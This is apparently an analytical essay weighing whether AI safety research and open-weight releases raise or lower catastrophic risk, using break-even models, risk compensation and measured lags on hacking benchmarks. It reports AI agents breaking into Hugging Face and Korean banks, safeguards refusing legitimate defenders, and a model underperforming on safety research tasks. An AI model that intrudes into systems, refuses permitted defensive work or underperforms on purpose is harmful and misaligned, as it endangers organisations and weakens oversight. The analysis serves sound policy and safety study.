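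The share of papers that needed the most advanced models was higher among the most cited quarter, at 7.3 per cent. It was also higher for research on monitoring and controlling untrustworthy models (8.9 per cent), probably because a weak model can't resist much. None of the 43 theoretical papers needed advanced models.

These figures count against the claim that most safety researchers need the latest models, but they don't show that past progress was useless to them. A model far behind the frontier today was near it a few years ago. The share of work that used weak models or none fell from 88 per cent in 2019–2022 to 61 per cent in 2023, after capable chatbots appeared. The analysis also can't show what safety researchers would have discovered if AI had advanced more slowly.

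### A break-even condition

Whether a piece of safety research helps on balance depends on three quantities:

risk removed > months lost × value of a month

AI safety research reduces the total risk of catastrophe if the risk it removes from AI systems of a given capability is larger than the risk it adds by making those systems arrive sooner. The added risk, in percentage points, is the number of months by which the research speeds up their arrival, multiplied by the number of points by which one more month of preparation would lower the risk.

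Suppose a project removes 1 point of risk but speeds up AI by half a month. If each month of speedup adds 0.4 points of risk, the project adds 0.2 points and lowers risk by 0.8 overall. If each month adds 3 points, the project adds 1.5 and raises risk by 0.5 overall. The two effects cancel out at 2 points a month.

People can therefore agree on everything a project does and still disagree about whether it should go ahead. The value of an extra month of preparation depends partly on how large they think the total risk is. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent. If the risk were 10 per cent and each extra month cut it by 3 percentage points, less than four months would remove all of it. Someone who believes a month is worth 3 points must think either that the risk is much higher than 10 per cent or that only a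 few extra months would cut it by that much.

Time close to the arrival of dangerous systems is probably worth more than time now, because researchers will have better models to study and governments will take the problem more seriously. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2023 that faster progress now also slows later progress, because companies use up the easy improvements earlier. If a speed-up takes away 12 months now but adds 6 months near the end, and the later months are worth twice as much, the two effects cancel out. Christiano still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful, though less so than it seemed. A preliminary, informal analysis of past technologies found no sign that large advances slow later progress, but it had little data.

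### How many months does safety research cost?

In 2023 Christiano also defended the work on RLHF as a sensible first step towards supervising more powerful systems. He argued that it had little effect on the speed of AI because companies had other ways to make chatbots useful, such as training them to imitate good answers written by people, and someone else would have developed RLHF before long. He blamed much of the excitement over ChatGPT on OpenAI's decision to release it free to the public. Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention.

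Christiano's general estimate was that if 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about speeding up AI, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. Even 10 per cent more people working on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers should add less, since speed is not their aim. If dangerous systems are 50 months away, a 1 per cent speed-up brings them forward by about half a month, as in the example above.

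The true share of safety researchers may be well below 10 per cent. Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated from a search that about 1 in 100 papers from 2021 concerned safety. But they add that people who worry about very powerful AI may have an unusually large effect on its development, because they are more interested in building it than most researchers.

Critics of Christiano's estimate make this point more strongly. People worried about safety helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that have done most to advance AI. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that OpenAI's drive to build larger models led Google and others to compete. On this view, an average over all safety researchers doesn't capture the few with the largest effects.

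Christiano replied that safety-minded people at OpenAI sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. They did so on purpose, so he didn't count it as a side effect of safety research. One side is estimating the effect of research on how to make AI safe, while the other is estimating the effect of everything that people worried about AI have done, including starting companies. The first effect could be well under 1 per cent while the second is large.

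The 1 per cent estimate is also a rough judgement, as Christiano said, and a few discoveries could matter far more than the average. Merely showing that something is possible can speed up competitors. Hobbhahn and Räuker cite EleutherAI, which publishes open AI models, for the view that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper describing it.

### What if developers spend the safety gain?

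A safety method can also shorten the time available by making developers willing to build or release more dangerous models, even if it gives no one a new technical idea. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models a company that chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but a company facing competition may use it to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk.

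A related paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), writes the trade-off as a formula:

safety = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is what the company spends on safety, p is the performance of its system and A is how much safety it gets for its money. α sets how quickly extra spending adds safety, and θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is 0.5 and a research breakthrough raises A by 20 per cent while safety spending stays the same, performance can rise by 44 per cent before safety falls back to its old level, because 1.2 × 1.44^(−0.5) = 1.

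Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions about the method and about how companies win, and Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. If companies have already pushed performance as far as they can, they can't trade the added safety for more performance, so the breakthrough makes AI safer. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless.

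Rivals are not necessary for a full offset. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single company that chooses how powerful a system to release after other people have done the safety research. If C is the system's capability and S the amount of safety research, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The company values a catastrophe at 0 and a good outcome at C + k, where k is the value it puts on a world without AI. It chooses C to maximise

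e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k when S is larger than k, and no AI at all otherwise. When k is 0, the company sets C equal to S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is always e^(−1), or 37 per cent, however much safety research anyone does. When k is positive, more research makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows this for k = 1, both without a limit on capability and with a limit of 3:

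| Safety research (S) | Capability, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With little safety research, the company releases nothing, so nothing can go wrong. More research makes a release worthwhile and so creates some risk. Aeroplanes show the same pattern. If they crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying about as much as they wanted to, further safety work reduced the number of crashes. In the table, extra research starts to help when the company reaches the limit of 3.

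The answer depends mainly on whether fear of accidents is holding AI companies back. A commenter on the notes argued that it is not, in which case nothing offsets the benefit of safety research. The notes' author agreed that companies were showing little restraint, but thought they might show more as AI becomes more dangerous. Later accounts, from 2026, also suggest that companies are moving about as fast as they can. If so, easing their fear probably offsets little of safety research's benefit now, but it could offset more if companies become frightened enough to slow down.

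Models of an AI race and the little experimental evidence available differ on how much the level of risk affects racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two companies that face a shared risk of disaster. The companies can race forever only when the risk is low, so safety research that lowers it could keep a race going. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, and much less on the size of the risk or their general attitude to risk. If companies behave like these participants, making AI safer won't make them much bolder. The experiment used a simplified game, though, and an AI company has far more at stake.

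### Safety methods that only careful companies use

Some critics of safety research worry about methods that slow down the companies using them. Without laws that require these methods, careful companies adopt them and fall behind reckless ones that don't. Investors then favour the leaders, who also have the best AI to help with their research. The safety research makes careful companies safer but less likely to build the most powerful systems.

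Suppose a careful company has a 70 per cent chance of building the first dangerous system, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. A reckless rival has the other 30 per cent, with a 20 per cent risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 per cent. New safety tests cut the careful company's risk to 6 per cent but delay its models. If its chance of being first falls to 50 per cent, the total risk is still 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 per cent. If its chance falls further, the tests increase the total risk, even though they make the company's own system safer and do nothing to speed up AI.

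The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the first step of this argument. It warns that a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to less careful competitors. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence about how well these will work in the long run. The step from a modest delay to a lasting lead for reckless companies is weaker, because nobody has shown that this happens and a careful company could make up for the delay with better products.

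This objection also applies less to methods that make products better, since reckless companies want those too. But those methods are the most likely to speed up AI, so the earlier objection may apply to them.

### Should safety researchers leave the leading companies?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work at these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejects two common justifications for the race: that the United States must beat China, and that each company must win because only it will use AI responsibly.

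Bengio grants that people inside the companies have more information and resources than outsiders, but he asks them to consider joining organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio wants to hire the people he is advising, which justifies examining his argument carefully but not dismissing it.

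The call followed several public warnings from people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at the company publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

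The best argument for staying on an AI company's safety team is that someone worse would take the job. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel they must either give up their jobs to less conscientious people or take part in something that could do enormous harm. Benton left to join the evaluator METR and argues that companies won't slow down while the public can't see what they are doing. Others have moved the opposite way, such as Carlsmith (2025), who explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* the decision to leave a large funder of safety research for a job shaping the character of Anthropic's models.

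Critics say that incentives favour such moves. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that people who plan to do only safety research at a leading company misunderstand the company's priorities. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) thinks that too many people try to influence AI companies from within and too few put pressure on them from outside, because most of the money and prestige is on the inside. Douglas also suggests that some junior researchers avoid criticising companies they may want to work for. Such incentives would bias people towards staying, but they would not show that staying is wrong.

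The break-even condition applies to one person's decision as well as to a whole field. The decision depends on the difference between the person and whoever would replace them. Suppose a researcher would remove 0.02 points of risk in a year and her replacement would remove 0.01. Staying removes an extra 0.01, so she should leave if she could remove more than that elsewhere. Someone who mainly makes models easier to sell has a stronger reason to leave, unless a replacement would do that work just as well. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and they surely differ between jobs. Bengio's advice may therefore be right for some safety researchers and wrong for others, such as those whose findings could persuade a company to delay a release.

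### What researchers have measured

A model's score on a safety test can rise just because the model has become more capable. For this reason, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that safety research should make models safer than they would have become by default. Suppose a new method raises a model's safety and capability scores by 10 points each. If models that gain 10 points of capability usually gain 8 points of safety anyway, the method added only 2 points of safety beyond what the capability gain would usually bring.

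In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested how common this problem was. They combined many language models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score for each model, then checked how closely various safety tests correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, while tests of social bias did so much less. The models are now old, but the problem applies to any new test. Anyone who counts improvements on tests that correlate strongly with capability as reductions in risk could badly overestimate what safety research has achieved. The result doesn't show that capable models are safe or how much safety research speeds up AI.

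Truthfulness tests illustrate the difficulty because a single score combines gains in capability with gains in safety. A model may give more true answers because it knows more, which is a gain in capability. It may also do so because it is better at judging how sure it is or more willing to say what it believes, which are mainly gains in safety.

AI now speeds up both capabilities and safety research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. In safety research, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

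These results don't show whether AI helps safety research more than capabilities research. METR's estimate concerns how fast models improve at a single company, while Chen and colleagues counted reductions in faults that researchers already knew how to measure. The most worrying faults may be ones nobody can measure yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which suggests AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Even if AI doubled the speed of both, governments would have half as long to write laws before dangerous systems arrived.

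Each of these measurements informs at most one part of the break-even condition. *Safetywashing* helps correct estimates of the risk removed, and METR's work helps show how quickly time is running out, but nobody has measured the value of a month. To estimate the net effect directly, researchers would have to compare our world with one in which people had done less safety research, and they can't randomly assign worlds to treatments. The outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they can't count cases either. By the time they could, the models and safety methods would probably have changed. People also disagree about what counts as harm, since some see the early arrival of powerful AI as a benefit.

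The net sign is easier to judge for some kinds of research than for others. Theoretical work that no company can use in a product barely speeds up AI, so even a small reduction in risk makes it worthwhile. Tests that reveal dangers in models that companies would have released anyway are also worthwhile, as long as careful companies are not the only ones that respond to them. A method like RLHF is harder to judge because it could both remove a lot of risk and bring dangerous systems forward by months. If Christiano is right that others would soon have developed RLHF, it sped up AI only a little, but its benefit would also be small unless having it earlier helped safety researchers with harder problems.

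## Do open weights raise or lower the risk from AI?

Most leading American AI companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can see what users ask for, block dangerous requests and ban users. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it privately. The developer loses control over how people use it, which makes misuse easier, but outsiders can study the model and use it to defend themselves.

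In 2026, open-weight models helped both defenders and attackers. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed models, whose weights are private. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what usually takes days. OpenAI then admitted that the attackers were its own closed models (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). At the end of September, South Korean banks discovered break-ins by someone who had used open-weight models.

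### What a developer gives up and what others gain

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw it. Users can remove the safeguards. Licences are a weak substitute because developers can't easily enforce them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it.

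On the other side, some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own systems and rely on it not to change without warning. Open weights also give people an alternative to the few companies that sell the best closed models. In July 2026, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

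Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also warned about open models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models. Neither Delangue nor Brockman is neutral, since Delangue's company hosts open models and Brockman's competes with them.

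### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ask researchers to estimate marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools, such as search engines. They argue that counting every crime in which someone used an open model would overstate this risk, because criminals broke into computers long before anyone published a language model. Their method requires researchers to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show how much risk open models add and how easily people could defend against it.

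Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and 130 if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk before defenders respond is 30 attacks a year, even if the criminals use the new model in all 130. If defenders then use the same model to stop 45 of the 130, the release lowers the total from 100 to 85, but if they stop only 20, it raises the total to 110.

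Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not shown how much risk open models added. From the evidence they had, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which are hard to defend against.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, used the same concept in a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested in an executive order the year before. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, test models and be ready to act.

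Both conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Since then, open models have gained the ability to carry out some network attacks by themselves, and criminals have used them against banks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The Next Web reports that the White House's new voluntary framework for checking models' hacking abilities covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

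### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time. A bank with access to a new closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in the bank's systems before an open model catches up.

In its July 2026 analysis, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

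The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best even then. AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but the lower figure applies only to the best open models.

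The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also gives the network result less weight than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. But it did not tune the open models for the tests and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

The best open models have improved since. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a joint test by the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. With so few runs,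 Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 flaws in Chrome's software, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

Other measures give different lags between open and closed models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, shows the reverse, with a longer lag on hacking than overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests with private questions.

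| Source | What was compared | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on 70 hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on all abilities | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models on all abilities, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
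| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |

Public questions can end up in training data, which may be why open models look closer to closed ones on public tests. The table doesn't show whether the gap on hacking is still shrinking. Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap is longer than AISI's lowest July estimate, but the two groups used different tests, and closed models had made a large jump in April. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match that jump.

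The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Suppose that once a closed model can exploit a set of flaws, organisations fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month. They will have fixed 34 per cent after four months, 52 per cent after seven and 65 per cent after ten. If the lag shrinks from ten months to four, attackers with open models will find nearly twice as many flaws unfixed.

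Price can matter as much as the lag. AISI estimates that a full-length run of the network attack costs about $85 with either Anthropic Opus model it tested and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt independently had a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 88 per cent. An open model that looks far behind after ten runs may therefore not be far behind for an attacker with a modest budget and many possible targets.

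### What if the better model refuses to help?

Lags compare models' abilities, but a criminal also cares whether a model will comply with harmful requests. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards off, but the public can only use those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, argues that, unless something prevents it, every leading model will eventually be capable enough to give terrorists meaningful help, and that the critical variable will then be which requests a model will comply with.

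Suppose a closed model could complete 60 per cent of a criminal's tasks but attempts only a tenth of them, while an open model could complete 30 per cent and attempts them all. The closed model completes 6 per cent and the open one 30 per cent, so the weaker model is five times as useful to the criminal. If poor safeguards let the closed model attempt nine-tenths of the tasks, it would complete 54 per cent, and the open model would add little. Better safeguards on closed models therefore reduce total risk but increase the marginal risk of open ones.

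Safeguards on closed models also make open models more useful to defenders, as Hugging Face discovered. The company said its experience was not an argument against those safeguards, and advised other defenders to have an open model ready before they need one. Giving trusted defenders access to closed models without the usual refusals could also help. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. If registration worked quickly and widely, defenders would lose less when a developer decided not to publish its weights.

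Developers rarely test what happens when safeguards are removed. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for RAND, a research organisation, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They compared each family with their own proposals for evaluating the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met the first four proposals, and most met none. The developers published little of the evidence needed to judge whether their models were dangerous.

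The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. This conclusion about control is much better established than any estimate of the resulting harm.

### Compared with what?

The risk that a release adds depends on what would have happened without it. In October 2026 Moonshot released an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

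| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Moonshot's release was less risky than an uncut one, but it probably increased the risk from anyone who had only Kimi K3, compared with releasing nothing. An attacker who already had V4.1-Flash gained nothing on this test. This last comparison reflects Moonshot's aim of not publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of hacking ability, quoted in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

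Removing the data probably reduced the benefit as well as the harm. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is likely to be worse at showing defenders which ones matter. The test scores therefore don't show how the removal affected the net sign.

Moonshot's standard has a weakness when several developers use it. If three companies each have an equally capable model ready, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no marginal risk because the other two will publish anyway. Together, though, the three releases add a large risk, because attackers gain a capability they would not have had if all three companies had held back. The baseline also rises with every release, so each small step in a series can look harmless.

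A delayed release is another possible comparison. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security firms took part in the testing. At the repair rate in the example above, two weeks would be enough to fix about 5 per cent of flaws. The delay could matter more if the firms concentrated on the most dangerous ones.

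A government also has to consider what other countries' developers will do. If the United States restricted only American open models, attackers could download Chinese ones, and legitimate users would probably switch to them too. Sacks similarly objected to limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform "without issue", citing 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to.

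The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party worry more about where open models come from than about openness. After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the two committees reported in November that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor gave the investigators documents and briefings. The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which cost Congress $5 billion to replace. A model would be harder to remove, since people can modify it, rename it and build it into other products. One of their main recommendations is an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would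 promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. For these politicians, more open weights would reduce risk if they came from American developers and increase it if they came from Chinese ones.

Their evidence is good on adoption and weaker on harm. They drew partly on classified briefings that outsiders can't check, and the risks they stress, such as dependence and hidden behaviour, are mostly about the future. They also report that an American developer found Z.ai's newest model about as good at building complete exploits as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. They conclude that nobody can assume Chinese models are safely six months behind on hacking. But Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months on a broader set of hacking tests, so the conclusion may be true of building exploits but not of hacking in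 general.

Chinese releases also may not continue. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, and InternetUA reports that in October China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, an American release would add more risk and more benefit than it does now.

### Harms caused and harms prevented

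In a laboratory, testers can measure what a model can do, how far it lags behind other models, and how strong its safeguards are. The harm it causes or prevents also depends on what attackers and defenders do with it, and on what they would have done otherwise.

Randomised trials can measure how much a model helps beginners, which is one part of this question. In 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The researchers estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered them or more than doubled their chances. To have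 an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6 per cent rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as it had.

An earlier trial by OpenAI, with 50 biologists and 50 students, also found small gains that were not statistically significant. These trials are reassuring about the models they tested, but much better models have come out since. The trials also compare AI with the internet, not open weights with closed ones. If a closed model and an open one gave a novice the same help, the open one would add risk only by being harder to monitor or less likely to refuse.

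The South Korean attacks are the clearest case of actual harm. President Lee Jae Myung said that people can now hack with AI "even without specialized skills" (Smalley 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that 16 firms had lost about 100,000 personal records by mid-October.

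*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker combined a Chinese hacking tool called ARTEX with two open-weight models, V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and the American model Grok 4.6, and ran them through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The open models may have made the attacks possible. But the attacker might have managed with Grok alone, or with older software, since regulators found security weaknesses at 130 of the 555 financial firms they checked. The marginal risk is the difference between the records lost and the number that would have been lost without the open models, which nobody observed.

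The benefits are even harder to count. Hugging Face's investigation is well documented but only one case, and an older open model might have done the same job. Sacks's 15 bugs would count as a benefit only if nobody else would have fixed them before an attacker found them. No one has added up such cases. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models' economic value and had to infer it from related work, such as an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. That estimate covers far more than AI and doesn't measure safety.

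Some of the benefit to safety research is easier to see. In the analysis of 477 safety papers and posts discussed earlier, nearly two-thirds of the main results used weaker models or none, so researchers can do a lot with open models that trail by several months. But the analysis doesn't measure how many disasters that research averted. Its finding also weakens the case for publishing the latest weights, since last year's open models would serve many of the same researchers.

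The known cases may also give a biased picture, though nobody knows in which direction. Companies seldom announce attacks they prevented, and investigators learn which models a criminal used only when the criminal is careless or unlucky.

### Different dangers, different signs

The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix them, so open weights could plausibly help either side more. Much depends on how fast defenders act. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The developers had already fixed the flaws, so the remaining danger came from the delay in delivering the fixes. If browser makers shortened that delay, the same open model would pose less risk.

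The balance is less favourable in biology, where a vaccine can take months or years to develop and distribute, and few defenders need an unrestricted model to make one. A dangerous open model would therefore help attackers more than defenders, though the trials of novices suggest that laboratory skill still limits what attackers can do with it. Fake sexual images are probably the clearest case of harm, because victims gain almost nothing from being able to download the software. An average over all these areas would combine effects of opposite sign, as in the example of the contraceptive pill.

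The sign can also change as models improve. An attacker who wants to take over a network has to complete a chain of steps, like the 32 in AISI's simulation. If a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, it completes the whole chain about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it completes 19 per cent of chains, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent. For a defender who uses the model to check one component at a time, the same improvement only raises the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent. Open weights may therefore help defenders more while models are unreliable, and a small further improvement could reverse this.

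Models appear to be crossing such a threshold. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. The sign could later change back, because a defender needs to break only one link in the attack chain, and cheap, reliable models would help small organisations find that link. But a developer who discovers that a released model has crossed the threshold can keep the next one private but can't recall copies already downloaded.

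## How should one decide when the sign is unknown?

A government that can't tell whether a job-training scheme helps people find work may wait for better evidence. If the scheme would have worked, waiting leaves some people unemployed who would otherwise have had jobs. An unknown sign is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer doing nothing.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, notes that officials commonly keep an existing policy unless there is considerable evidence that a new one is better. This practice treats adopting a bad policy as a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, and Manski sees no intrinsic reason to do so.

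Suppose a scheme would cause either 3 more or 2 fewer of every 100 unemployed people to find work, and nobody knows which. Three common rules for deciding what to do give three different answers.

### Expected value

The first rule is to multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. If p is the probability that the scheme helps,

expected value = 3 × p − 2 × (1 − p) = 5p − 2

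The scheme's expected effect on jobs is positive when p, the probability that it raises employment, is above 40 per cent, and the government should then adopt it for everyone. The decision depends on the sizes of the possible effects as well as on which sign is more likely. With p at 45 per cent, the scheme is more likely to do harm than good, but adopting it still adds 0.25 jobs per 100 people on average.

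The difficulty is finding p. Manski's bounds give a range of possible effects without showing which are likely, and the share of analyses that find a positive effect isn't the probability that the effect is positive. Someone has to estimate p by judgement. If two officials read the same studies and one settles on 30 per cent and the other on 50, the first should reject the scheme and the second should adopt it.

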